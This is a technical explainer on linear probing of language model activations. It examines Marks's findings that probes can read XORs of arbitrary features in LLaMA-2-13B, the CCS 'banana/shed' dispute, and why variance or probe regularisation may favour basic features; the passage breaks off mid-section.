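# Does activation variance explain why linear probes find basic features rather than XORs?

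## What did researchers find when they probed language models for XORs?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer it produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, each activation has 5,120 entries. Much of the research on how language models work internally tries to find out what information activations carry.

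A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property of the input. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes linear probes as a widely used way to discover what a network encodes implicitly. The probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and gives one answer if the sum exceeds a threshold and the other if it does not. The weights define a direction in activation space, so a probe that is accurate on new inputs shows that activations differ along that direction according to the property. Researchers have not settled how generally features correspond to directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that every feature a network uses corresponds to a direction, from a weak one, that some features do. It lists exceptions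 to the strong hypothesis, such as days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle.

Marks (2024) reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* that linear probes can read the exclusive-or (XOR) of two unrelated yes/no features from a language model's activations. Given features of a sentence such as "begins with the name Alice" and "contains the word not", a probe could tell whether exactly one of them held. This is odd because a model has no obvious use for that information. It also raises a problem for probing, because a probe for a simple feature should also pick up its XORs with other features, and so fail when one of those other features changes. Yet many probes keep working. One explanation is that the simple features account for much more of the variation in activations than their XORs do.

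### Four points in a plane

The two basic features, a and b, are the ones treated as a starting point. Each is +1 for yes and −1 for no, so every input sits at one of the four corners of a square.

| a | b | a AND b | a OR b | a XOR b | product ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | yes | no | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | yes | yes | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | yes | yes | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | no | no | +1 |

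A linear probe in this plane is a straight line with "yes" on one side. The line a + b = 1 cuts off the corner where both features hold, which gives AND. The line a + b = −1 cuts off the corner where neither holds, which gives OR. No line gives XOR, because its two "yes" corners are diagonally opposite. Such a line would need an expression pa + qb + c that is positive at both "yes" corners and negative at both "no" corners. For either pair, the p and q terms cancel when the two values are added, leaving 2c, so c would have to be both positive and negative. One commenter on Marks's post pointed out that a line can represent 14 of the 16 yes/no functions of two features. The exceptions are XOR and its opposite.

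A third direction makes it possible to separate the "yes" corners from the "no" corners with a flat plane. In this coding the XOR is −ab, so if each corner's height is −ab, the two "yes" corners sit above zero, the two "no" corners sit below it, and the plane at height zero separates them. A network in which XOR is linearly readable must therefore have a third direction, the XOR direction, along which activations vary with ab.

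The product also turns up inside AND. If AND counts 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

AND = (1 + a + b + ab) / 4.

The constant, a and b are already available. The only other term in a conjunction is the product of a and b, which is the XOR up to its sign. So a network that stores "a and b both hold" along a separate direction also makes the XOR readable, whether or not the network uses it.

The same algebra works for the activations themselves. Take a balanced dataset, with equal numbers of inputs at each corner, and average the activations at each corner. The four averages always fit the form

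m + a·u + b·v + ab·w,

where m is the overall average and u, v and w are vectors. The vector u is the effect of a, v is the effect of b, and w is what statisticians call their interaction. If the effect of a on the activation is the same whatever b is, then w is zero and the four averages form a parallelogram, from which no probe can read XOR. If the effect of a changes with b, w is not zero, and a probe can read the XOR along it provided that w is large enough to stand out from everything else that varies.

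All this assumes that the four groups of inputs form tight clusters. One commenter gave a counterexample in which a is true when one number exceeds one half and b is true when another does, with both numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. No straight line can then separate even the inputs where a AND b is true from all the others. Marks agreed that the definition fails in this case, but said he expected activations to cluster around their group's average. The square represents them accurately if they do.

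### The dispute over "banana" and "shed"

Marks ran his experiments to win an argument that began with *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper about methods meant to find out what a model knows without using labels. The best-known of these methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses pairs of texts that contain the same question with opposite answers. CCS looks for a probe that is confident and assigns the two texts probabilities that add up to one. Before this search, a normalisation step groups the texts by answer and subtracts each group's average activation, so that a probe cannot simply detect which answer comes at the end.

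Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both texts in a pair. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the unsupervised methods scored 50% on sentiment, which is chance, because they had sorted the texts by the random word. With CCS, this depended on the random starting weights, but a substantial number of runs separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on the open model Mistral-7B in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. CCS averaged 53% on sentiment, while logistic regression, which had the labels, reached 94%, showing that the model's activations did contain the sentiment.

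Marks could not see how CCS had found a probe that detects "Banana". Both texts in a pair end in the same random word, so such a probe gives both the same probability. That is as inconsistent as a probe can be, so CCS should reject it.

Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, answered that the probe had found the XOR of "ends in Banana" and "contains the negative answer". This XOR equals "ends in Banana" in the text with the positive answer and the reverse in the text with the negative answer, so the two probabilities add up to one, as CCS requires. CCS classifies a question by averaging the positive text's probability with one minus the negative text's, which gives exactly "ends in Banana". The normalisation removes the direction that separates positive from negative answers but leaves the XOR intact, because the XOR has the same average in both groups.

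This works only if the model has an XOR direction for two features as arbitrary as these. Shah thought it did, partly because of plots that the paper had not included. He reasoned that with a, b and their XOR all available, every yes/no function of a and b can be read linearly, which is useful for later computation. He guessed that this was a common pattern, but did not claim that it held for every pair of features.

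Marks found the claim hard to believe because it implies that probes should fail in ways researchers don't generally see. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on data where b is always −1. On that data −ab equals a, so the XOR direction carries the same information as the direction for a. If activations vary equally along both, logistic regression gives both equal weight and the probe computes a − ab. When the probe is tested on data where b is +1, it computes a − a, which is zero for every input, so it does no better than chance. Any feature that stayed fixed in training and changed afterwards would ruin a probe in the same way.

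*Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a small artificial network, gives a simpler version of the argument, summarising Marks as arguing that such a probe is as likely to find the XOR as the basic feature. Marks presented that version as a warm-up and labelled it incorrect. In his considered version, the probe finds a mixture of the two directions, and the conclusion depends on how much of each the mixture contains.

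### The experiment

For data, Marks went back to two sets of statements from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. One set, cities, contains about 1,500 sentences of the form "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", some true and some false. The other, neg_cities, contains the same sentences with "not" inserted. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the city statements and of their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. That gave him three features:

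- has_alice: the statement begins with "Alice:" and not with "Bob:".
- has_not: the statement contains the word "not".
- label: the statement is true.

All eight combinations occur. For instance, "Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States" is no on has_alice, yes on has_not and no on label.

Marks ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B and took the layer 14 activation over the final token, which is always a full stop. He based that choice on the earlier paper, in which he and Tegmark swapped activations between runs of the model on true and false statements to see which ones changed whether it labelled a statement true or false. The activations over the closing punctuation were among those that did. They seem to contain information about the whole sentence, and because the final token is always the same, a probe cannot succeed by recognising the last word. (The paper gives layer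 15 for what Marks calls the same hidden state, perhaps because one of the two counts layers from zero.) He trained the probes by plain logistic regression on 80% of each set and measured accuracy on the remaining 20%.

The probes read the XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. One of these, has_not XOR label, could plausibly be useful to a model, since it amounts to whether the city really is in the country named. The more important result is for has_alice XOR has_not, because it is harder to see why a model would track whether a sentence comes from Alice or contains a "not", but not both. Shah suggested in the comments that a model might need an XOR with has_not to capture the effect of the "not", and so might compute such XORs all the time but use only some of them. Marks thought this hypothesis was sensible.

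Marks also found accurate probes for the XOR in two variants. In one, he moved the names to the end of the statement and took the activation over the name itself. In the other, he used the setup from the original argument, with random text generated by a LLaMA model followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". He regarded the second as the stronger example of an XOR with no use, since Shah's suggestion about "not" does not cover it.

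Marks called the claim "representation of arbitrary XORs", or RAX. In its strongest form, the claim is that whenever a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR. By "linearly represents" he meant only that an accurate linear probe exists. This is weaker than his usual meaning, because the model might never use the direction the probe finds.

The strongest form of the claim, that models linearly represent the XOR of any two features, cannot hold for an unlimited number of features. If the XOR of a and b counts as a feature, so does its XOR with a third feature c, and N features produce about 2^N combinations. A commenter on the post used a theorem of Forster's to show that a representation needs roughly 2^(N/2) dimensions before linear probes can read all of them. A representation with 5,120 dimensions therefore cannot support this for more than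 about two dozen independent features. Marks measured XORs of pairs, which are far fewer.

### Could the probes have scored without an XOR direction?

OR and XOR agree on three of the four combinations of feature values and differ only when both features are present. In a balanced dataset, a probe that actually computes "has_alice or has_not" therefore scores 75% on the XOR without needing a third direction, so XOR results should be compared with 75% rather than 50%. Near-perfect accuracy is well above 75%, but several of the weaker results below are not.

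Marks also ran a control for the OR shortcut. He split the statements into negated and unnegated groups and subtracted each group's average activation from its members. In the notation above, where b is has_not, this removes m + b·v and leaves a·u + ab·w. No linear probe can then read has_not or use the OR shortcut, and if w were zero, the best possible score on the XOR would fall to 50%. Probes still read has_alice XOR has_not and has_not XOR label with good accuracy. This is the strongest evidence in the post that the interaction is real. Since the subtraction is the same kind of step as the normalisation in CCS, the result also supports Shah's account of how CCS could end up separating bananas from sheds.

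Marks also tested whether any big enough network would do this, even without training. Activations go through many rounds of nonlinear processing and have thousands of dimensions, so one of those dimensions might line up with the XOR by luck. Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B by permuting each parameter along its last dimension, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps many of the statistical properties of its weights. Probes could still read has_alice and has_not in the shuffled network, as expected, since the word "Alice" always enters as the same vector. The probe for their XOR did not exceed 75% accuracy, which suggests that the XOR direction depends on training.

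That conclusion is weaker than the one from centring. A commenter objected that a shuffled network is a poor comparison, since one would expect only a trained model to form representations that are good for many tasks at once, and XORs could be a side effect of those representations even if the model does not use them. Fabien Roger tried small random networks and found that XORs became readable when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when it contained only one. Chance alone can therefore produce XOR directions under some conditions, but it is unclear whether real models meet those conditions.

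### Objections and attempts to repeat the result

Some of the shuffled network's accuracies also fell below 50%, and readers asked how a sensible probe could do worse than guessing. The cause was the way Marks had split the data, a point Marks conceded. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If the random split puts four of the true ones and two of the false ones into training, the probe learns that "India" suggests truth, but the test set has one true statement and three false ones. When a small balanced dataset is split at random, a pattern like this in the training set is reversed in the test set.

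The dataset was also small for the purpose, with about 2,400 training statements and 5,120 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can typically fit any labelling of its training data, including a random one, so only the test accuracies are informative. The dependence between training and test statements should lower test accuracy for has_alice XOR has_not. A statement and its negation carry the same name and differ in "not", so they have opposite values of this XOR, and a probe that had merely memorised cities would get the partner wrong. For has_not XOR label, the dependence raises test accuracy, because a statement and its negation share the same value, which makes a test statement easier if its negation was in the training set. The flaw is therefore less of a threat to the has_alice XOR has_not result, which surprised people most.

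Marks reran the experiment on 10,000 inputs. Each consisted of random text from a LLaMA model, then either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". The accuracies far below 50% disappeared. He rightly called this only a sanity check. In the shuffled network, probes seem to have read even has_true poorly, because the activation came from the token after it. If a probe can't read a feature, its failure to read an XOR of that feature isn't evidence of anything. He thought a proper test would need features that are not tied to single tokens and are undoubtedly linearly readable.

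One reader tried something close to that on an internal model and got a much weaker result. The reader put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of Amazon product reviews, trained probes on a random sample of 100,000, and looked for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. Probes for the name and the sentiment were each more than 90% accurate, but probes for the XOR reached at most 75%, depending on the layer. A probe can score 75% by computing OR instead, so at face value the result is no evidence of an XOR direction. The result may be slightly stronger than that, because errors in reading either feature lower the score OR can reach. If sentiment is read correctly 90% of the time, OR would score only about 70%. The reader had low confidence in the finding, and Marks asked for the dataset so that he could try it on LLaMA-2-13B.

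XORs were also hard to find in Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of LLaMA-2-13B. A commenter who had looked for them reported that XOR accuracy rose above 75% only at the last layer, and only at training step 16,000. Another reader wondered whether the original result depended on short, simple and uniform texts, and would fade on longer and more varied ones.

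Both failures fit a narrower claim than RAX, that XOR directions are easy to find in a large model when both features are about which words are present. The presence of "Alice" or "not" is such a feature, but the sentiment of a product review isn't. However, Marks could also read XORs formed with label, the truth of a statement about a city, which isn't that kind of feature either.

### Transfer from Alice to Bob, and from plain statements to negated ones

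Researchers now had a model known to have XOR directions, on which they could test the prediction Marks had used to argue against Shah. The test measures transfer, which is the accuracy of a probe trained on data where b has one value and tested on data where b has the other.

Marks trained a probe for label on statements that begin with "Alice:" and tested it on statements that begin with "Bob:". Because has_alice never changes in the training data, label and has_alice XOR label are indistinguishable there. According to the argument from equal variation, the probe's accuracy should have dropped to 50% on the "Bob:" statements, but the probe generalized well.

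He then trained a probe for label on unnegated statements and tested it on negated ones. This time the probe transferred poorly. Marks and Tegmark had already noted that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". The poor transfer probably has to do with what has_not XOR label means.

With the same model, layer and target feature, one transfer works and another largely fails, so the existence of an XOR direction doesn't reliably predict whether a probe will transfer. Marks's plots suggested that the cases might differ in how much the activations vary along each direction, which he called the direction's salience. The name and the negation show up among the first few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, while their XOR appears only in later components. If has_alice XOR label is much less salient than label, a probe trained on Alice's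 statements would put little weight on it and would lose little accuracy on Bob's.

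## Why would greater variance make a probe prefer the basic feature?

Marks argued against Shah that a probe for a trained on data where b never changes should rely equally on a and a XOR b, so its accuracy should drop to 50% when b changes. But the truth probe that Marks trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's. The experiments had already shown that the XOR directions exist, so one of the argument's other assumptions is most likely wrong.

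### Stretching the cube

Marks questioned the assumption of equal variation. He pictured a cube whose axes are a, b and their XOR, with the four combinations of a and b at four of its eight corners. For the two corners where b is false, the direction that best separates a from not-a runs diagonally between the a axis and the XOR axis. For the two where b is true, it runs along the other diagonal, at right angles to the first, so a probe trained on one pair of corners is no use on the other.

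Stretching the cube along the a and b axes, but not the XOR axis, tilts both diagonals towards the a axis and therefore towards each other. A probe trained on examples where b is false then does better on examples where b is true, and it improves further as the stretch increases.

Marks had two reservations about this explanation. He didn't find it obvious why activations would vary more along basic features, which is a question about how models come to have XOR directions. He also pointed out that stretching brings the diagonals closer together but doesn't make them coincide, so the problem remains to some degree. XORs would still be a new reason to expect probes to transfer poorly.

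Shah gave two replies to the claim that the problem remains. The first was that a probe might ignore the XOR, or nearly ignore it, once a is twice as salient. He guessed that this wasn't the explanation, but said he didn't know what the theory of linear probes predicts. The second was that a probe can keep some weight on the XOR and still classify every input correctly, with slightly less confidence. If activations are twice as large along a, then a's contribution to the score still outweighs the XOR's after b has flipped.

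### How much accuracy does the probe lose?

Neither Marks nor Shah quantifies this. The formulas and figures in the rest of this section were derived for this report unless a source is named.

Suppose an activation has two relevant coordinates, αa and γab, in perpendicular directions, where α and γ are the lengths of the earlier vectors u and w. On a balanced dataset, a contributes α² to the variance and the XOR contributes γ². Each coordinate also has random noise with standard deviation σ, which represents everything else that differs between inputs, such as which city a statement is about. We can leave out the direction for b if it is perpendicular to the other two.

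In training, b is −1, so the second coordinate is −γa. The average activation is (α, −γ) when a holds and (−α, γ) when it doesn't. The simplest kind of probe, a mean-difference probe, subtracts the second average from the first and uses the result as its weights, so its direction is (α, −γ).

In testing b is +1, and the second coordinate becomes +γa. The probe's score is

α·αa − γ·γa = (α² − γ²)a,

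plus noise with standard deviation σ√(α² + γ²). The answer is right unless the noise reverses the sign, so

accuracy = Φ( (α² − γ²) / (σ√(α² + γ²)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. On fresh inputs where b is still −1, the two terms add up instead of cancelling, and the accuracy is Φ(√(α² + γ²)/σ). With α = 1 and σ = 0.5, the two formulas give these values:

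| Variance from the XOR (γ²) | Accuracy, b as in training | Accuracy, b changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.1 | 98.2% | 95.7% |
| 0.25 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 12.4% |

An XOR with a tenth of *a*'s variance lowers the probe's accuracy by two percentage points, and one with half of *a*'s variance lowers it by eighteen. At equal variance, accuracy falls to Marks's figure of 50%. When the XOR has more variance than *a*, the probe is wrong more often than right, because most of its score comes from the XOR signal, which has reversed.

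The middle column shows the opposite trend. When b is constant, the XOR provides a second noisy measurement of the same label, and averaging two noisy measurements is more accurate than using one. The probes that put the most weight on the XOR will therefore score best if they are tested only on held-out data of the same kind.

Halving the noise σ to 0.25 raises the probe's accuracy at γ² = 0.5 from 79% to 95%. With no noise, the probe gets every input right whenever α exceeds γ, however slightly. So Shah's second reply is exactly correct without noise and a good approximation when noise is low. In his example, activations are twice as large along a, so their variance is four times as large. This corresponds to the γ² = 0.25 row, where the probe reaches 91% even with noise.

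His first reply fails for this probe, as he had guessed. The weight on the XOR is γ/α times the weight on a, so it shrinks in proportion to that ratio rather than exponentially. When activations are twice as large along a as along the XOR, the XOR gets half as much weight as a. Its activation is also half as large, so it contributes a quarter as much to the score.

Most of this holds even if u and w aren't perpendicular. The trained direction is u − w, and once b has changed, changing a moves the activation along u + w. The dot product of these is |u|² − |w|² for any u and w, so the probe still puts the two groups in the right order exactly when u is longer than w. If v, the direction for b, overlaps with the probe's direction, changing b also shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the threshold in the wrong place. This can look like a failure caused by an XOR, but resetting the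 threshold fixes it.

### When many features stay fixed

Marks uses a case with only one fixed feature to conclude that a change in any fixed feature would ruin a probe. A typical training set has many fixed features, such as its language, topic and sentence form.

Suppose that k features stay fixed in training and that the model has an XOR direction for a with each of them, all perpendicular and all with variance γ². If j of the fixed features then change, the average score becomes

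(α² + (k − 2j)γ²)a.

With ten fixed features and every XOR as salient as a, the probe's score is 11a before any feature changes and 9a after one does. The probe still classifies correctly because a and the nine XORs that agree with it outweigh the one that flipped. It fails only when more than half of the fixed features change at once. So XORs of pairs don't produce the collapse that Marks described, even if they are as salient as the basic features.

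XORs of three or more features would produce 50% accuracy if a model represented every possible combination with equal salience. Changing any one fixed feature would then reverse exactly half of the combinations that contain a, so the total would be zero. However, giving every combination of N features its own perpendicular direction takes about 2^N dimensions, so a model with 5,120 dimensions could do this for only about twelve features. If the directions may overlap, Forster's theorem limits the number to about two dozen at most.

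With less salient XORs, the same formula gives a gradual decline in accuracy as more features change. Let α be 1 and σ be 0.5 as before, and let each of ten XORs have a twentieth of a's variance. Accuracy is 99.3% if nothing changes, 98.9% if one feature changes, 94.9% if five do and 79.3% if all ten do, so XORs that barely affect accuracy individually can lower it considerably together. Marks described much the same pattern in practice, with probes that often transfer but do steadily worse as the test data become less like the training data.

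If a feature is fixed in both the training and the test data, its XOR with a can't be told apart from a or the opposite of a. A researcher who measures the salience of a by its variance on a narrow dataset therefore includes the variance of all those XORs, and some of the basic feature's lead may come from them.

### When b varies in training

The competition between a and the XOR depends on b being constant. If b is +1 as often as −1, independently of a, the XOR predicts a correctly only half the time. A supervised probe with enough data then gives the XOR no weight, however salient it is, so variance isn't needed to explain why the probe finds a. Many real datasets fall between these two cases, with b nearly always the same.

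Ridge regression is a convenient way to study these, because its solution has an exact formula. It chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights. Write the XOR as −ab, so that it agrees with a when b is −1, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. If a fraction q of the training examples are counterexamples with b = +1, spread evenly over a, then ρ = 1 − 2q. Leave out the noise for now. The best weights, p on the first coordinate and r on the second, satisfy

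(α² + λ)p + αγρ·r = α

αγρ·p + (γ² + λ)r = γρ.

Solving the pair shows that p is proportional to α[γ²(1 − ρ²) + λ] and r to λγρ. The XOR's contribution to the score, relative to a's, is rγ/(pα), which comes to

λγ²ρ / (α²[γ²(1 − ρ²) + λ]).

If this ratio is below one, a still outweighs the XOR when b changes. With no counterexamples, ρ is 1 and the ratio is γ²/α² for any penalty, which matches the mean-difference probe. With counterexamples and no penalty it is zero. For α = 1 and λ = 0.01, the ratio falls quickly:

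| Share of counterexamples | γ² = 0.1 | γ² = 0.5 | γ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Salience makes a tenfold difference in the top row but very little difference in the rows from 5% down. When 5% of the examples are counterexamples, they remove 95% of the contribution of an XOR as salient as *a*. Counterexamples become the dominant influence once their share exceeds roughly λ/(4γ²). It takes more of them to suppress a faint XOR than a strong one, but a faint XOR also contributes less without them.

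Noise weakens this result. It adds σ² to the variance of each coordinate, which has the same effect on the equations as adding σ² to the penalty. With σ = 0.5, no penalty and 5% counterexamples, an XOR with γ² = 0.5 contributes 0.33 times as much as a, compared with 0.04 in the table. This weighting suits the training data, because an XOR that is right 95% of the time is useful evidence when the coordinate for a is unreliable.

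In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) exclude that explanation by studying tasks in which the reliable feature predicts the label perfectly. In their simplest dataset, which has the same form as this one, one coordinate always matches the label and the other matches it with probability p. As long as all four combinations occur, the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the two classes, puts no weight on the second coordinate, no matter how rare the counterexamples are or how large that coordinate is.

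Even so, Nagarajan and colleagues found two ways for a linear classifier to come to rely on the misleading feature. One is that gradient descent takes extremely long to remove the feature's influence. In the first steps, the loss is about the same on every example, so the weights move towards the average example, and the misleading feature gains weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Later steps reduce that weight relative to the rest, but the gradient shrinks as the fit improves. They proved that the misleading feature's contribution relative to the rest falls only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, and more slowly the closer p is to 1.

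With an exponential loss and two coordinates of size one, the misleading contribution levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of examples that are not counterexamples. At that point, the gradient from the counterexamples balances the gradient from the other examples. With 5% counterexamples, the limit is about 1.5. The other contribution keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time, so it takes millions of steps at a step size of one before the misleading contribution is less than a tenth of the other.

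The other way arises from the geometry of real data, and it affects even the maximum-margin classifier. Fitting more examples generally takes larger weights, because larger samples contain harder cases. A classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the misleading feature for the majority and fitting only the few exceptions with the reliable ones. If the misleading feature is ±1 and the required margin is one, the weight on that feature is at least 1 − 2√r, where r is the length of the weight vector that fits the exceptions alone, divided by the length of the one that fits everything. For r = 1/16, the weight is at least 0.5, so flipping the feature removes the whole margin. Nagarajan and colleagues saw this effect in a linear classifier trained on handwritten digits with an added two-valued "background" feature. When they reversed the background's correlation with the label at test time,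 accuracy fell further the stronger that correlation had been in training.

Probes on language models tend to have thousands of weights and not many more training examples than weights. If a training set of plain statements contains a handful of negated ones, a probe may fit those individually and keep using the XOR for the rest. The ridge table, which has only two coordinates, therefore probably understates how many counterexamples are needed.

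Marks and Shah disagreed about whether this was a new problem. Shah saw it as an ordinary spurious correlation between a and a XOR b. Marks accepted that description but thought the problem was much harder to deal with than usual, because researchers can balance a dataset for a few unwanted features but could hardly do so for every yes/no function of them.

When a and b are independent, the correlation between a and their XOR is minus the average of b, so balancing b removes it without the researcher having to think about the XOR. For XORs of three features, the two unwanted features have to agree as often as they disagree, which also follows if they are balanced and independent of each other. It is still difficult to know which features b might be, since a model represents so many.

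### Which probes depend on scale?

The mean-difference probe gives more weight to a larger coordinate by construction. Other probes favor a larger coordinate because they keep their weights small, and a larger coordinate needs less weight to have the same effect. Raising the score by one takes a weight of 1/α through *a* alone, or 1/γ through the XOR alone. If activations are three times as large along *a* as along the XOR, the XOR needs three times the weight.

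When b is constant and there is no noise, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least one is (α, −γ)/(α² + γ²), which uses both directions. Its length is 1/√(α² + γ²), which is less than the 1/α or 1/γ needed to use one direction alone. A method that minimises the length of the weights therefore never drops the weaker direction entirely, so Shah's first reply fails for such methods as well as for the mean-difference probe.

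Ridge regression keeps weights small through an explicit penalty. Plain logistic regression has no such penalty, but training it by gradient descent has a similar effect. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) for data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. On such data, increasing the weights can always reduce the logistic loss further, so the length of the weight vector goes to infinity. As the weights grow, the loss on each example shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary, and eventually only the closest examples affect the gradient. The direction of the weight vector therefore converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whatever the starting weights.

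A similar result was already known for squared error. When many weight vectors fit the data exactly, gradient descent starting from zero finds the shortest one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, draws this parallel, since in both cases training selects one of infinitely many solutions that make no training errors.

Convergence is slow here too. Soudry and colleagues showed that the distance to the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks as 1/log t, although the loss shrinks as 1/t, so a probe that stops training early may not have reached that direction. The first step from zero follows the difference between the class averages, so after that step the XOR's contribution relative to a's is γ²ρ/α². Ridge regression gives the same ratio when the penalty is very large. With b constant and no noise, the direction is (α, −γ) whenever training stops.

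These results apply fairly directly to Marks's probes. He used plain logistic regression with more dimensions than training examples, so the training data are almost certainly separable. Many weight vectors then classify the training data perfectly, and the optimiser or the software's default penalty determines which one the probe learns. Both usually favour short weight vectors, so it is reasonable to expect that his probes responded to salience.

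Some optimisers behave differently. Soudry and colleagues multiplied one coordinate of a small dataset by 20 and trained on it with both gradient descent and Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Gradient descent approached the maximum-margin direction, but Adam's solution still pointed elsewhere after two million passes through the data. In its first steps, Adam changes every weight by about the same amount. If a and the XOR each had their own activation entry, the ratio of the XOR's early contribution to a's would therefore be γ/α rather than γ²/α². For an XOR with a tenth of a's variance, this ratio would be 0.32 with Adam and 0.10 with gradient descent.

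The choice of penalty can also matter. An L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, would put all the weight on the larger of two such entries, and Shah's first reply would then be exactly right. But features in language models rarely have their own entries, and when they are spread over many entries, the result depends on how they are spread.

In *Compressed Computation*, a small network learned to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, and the same neurons also made the XORs readable. Reading out an XOR took weights about 2.4 times as large as reading out a single input, going by the weights the paper lists for its four classes of neuron. The paper concludes that typical penalties will probably favour the single input, and offers this as a reason why probes can transfer even though XORs are readable. Needing larger weights is much the same as having less variance,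 so this is the stretched cube again, described in terms of the probe's weights. The paper adds that an L1 penalty may reverse the preference in some versions of the network. Even when a penalty on squared weights favours the single input, the probe still uses a mixture of the two.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the difference between the class averages, as the mean-difference probe does, but then corrects for how much the activations vary within each class. If the noise has standard deviation σ₁ along a and σ₂ along the XOR, independently, the weights are α/σ₁² and −γ/σ₂². The two contributions are then in the ratio of α²/σ₁² to γ²/σ₂², so they depend on the size of each signal relative to its noise. Multiplying the XOR coordinate by ten leaves every prediction the same, because its signal and noise become ten times as large and its weight ten times as small.

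Mean-difference and LDA probes can generalize very differently. Let α = 1, σ₁ = 0.5, γ² = 0.1 and σ₂ = 0.1, so that the XOR has a tenth of a's variance but very little noise. If both probes are trained with b constant, the mean-difference probe gets 96% accuracy when b changes, while the LDA probe gets 5%. The LDA probe does worse because it relies more on the XOR, which has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than a.

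Logistic regression behaves like LDA in this respect when the classes overlap, because there is a single best set of weights and rescaling a coordinate only rescales its weight. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of case in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated data with two features that each predicted the label imperfectly, multiplied one of them, noise included, by factors of up to 64, and used LDA as the standard for how much a classifier should rely on each. Linear models showed relatively little preference for the amplified feature. Hermann and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model of a linear network, sensitivity to the two features doesn't depend on how much either is amplified.

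This is consistent with the results for ridge and maximum-margin probes. In those experiments, 3,200 examples determined the weights on just two underlying features, and the classes overlapped, so the optimiser had little influence on the weights. It has much more influence when a probe has 5,120 weights and only 2,400 examples. Unpenalised logistic regression can therefore be almost unaffected by scale on one dataset and sensitive to it on another.

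It isn't obvious which kind of probe a researcher should prefer. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of a feature's direction. One is the direction perpendicular to the boundary that best separates yes from no. The other is the direction in which an activation has to move for the model to treat the feature as having the opposite value. LDA estimates the first, and the difference between class averages estimates the second. The two are the same if the noise is equal in every direction, but in real activations it isn't. If XORs tend to lie along directions with little noise, the probes that classify best where b is constant will transfer worst.

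### Methods without labels

Unsupervised methods have no labels to distinguish a from an XOR, even when b varies freely. For some of them, variance alone determines which feature they find. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds the direction along which the data vary most. On balanced data with perpendicular directions, the first component follows whichever of a, b and their XOR has the greatest variance. With enough data, a 1% lead is sufficient. Shah's first reply holds here, since PCA's first component follows one direction rather than mixing them in proportion. When b is constant, however, a and the XOR vary together, and the first component is again a mixture of the two.

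The "banana" and "shed" experiments show how variance can determine which feature a probe finds. Subtracting the activation for one text in a pair from the activation for the other cancels whatever doesn't depend on the answer, including the direct effects of the review's sentiment and of the random last word. The normalisation removes the direct effect of the answer. Two pairwise interactions remain. The interaction between the answer and the sentiment determines which of the two texts is correct, and the interaction between the answer and the last word reveals the word. PCA on these differences finds whichever interaction is larger.

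Both candidate features in that experiment were therefore XORs, so the greater salience of basic features had no direct bearing on which one CCS found. Shah similarly remarked that truth is a basic feature in the thinking behind CCS but is fundamentally an XOR in the way the method pairs its texts. He also said that the distracting word had to be clean, because PCA might otherwise pick up another source of variation. CCS doesn't go by variance alone, but both XOR interactions meet its consistency requirement, and without labels nothing in the method favours sentiment over the random word. Which one it finds therefore depends on the size of the two interactions and the random starting weights.

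## How much more variance do basic features take up?

In the worked example, a probe's accuracy fell only slightly when b changed if the XOR had low variance, but fell a lot if the XOR had half of a's variance. Whether salience can explain the transfer that Marks saw therefore depends on how much more variance basic features have than XORs in real language models. Formulas and worked figures below that cite no source follow from the decomposition into u, v and w.

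### Dividing the variance between a, b and their XOR

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measure a feature's variance share with a regression that runs in the opposite direction to a probe. A probe predicts the feature from the activation, while this regression predicts every entry of the activation from the feature. For a yes/no feature it has only two predictions to make, the average activation for yes and the average for no. The variance share is its R²:

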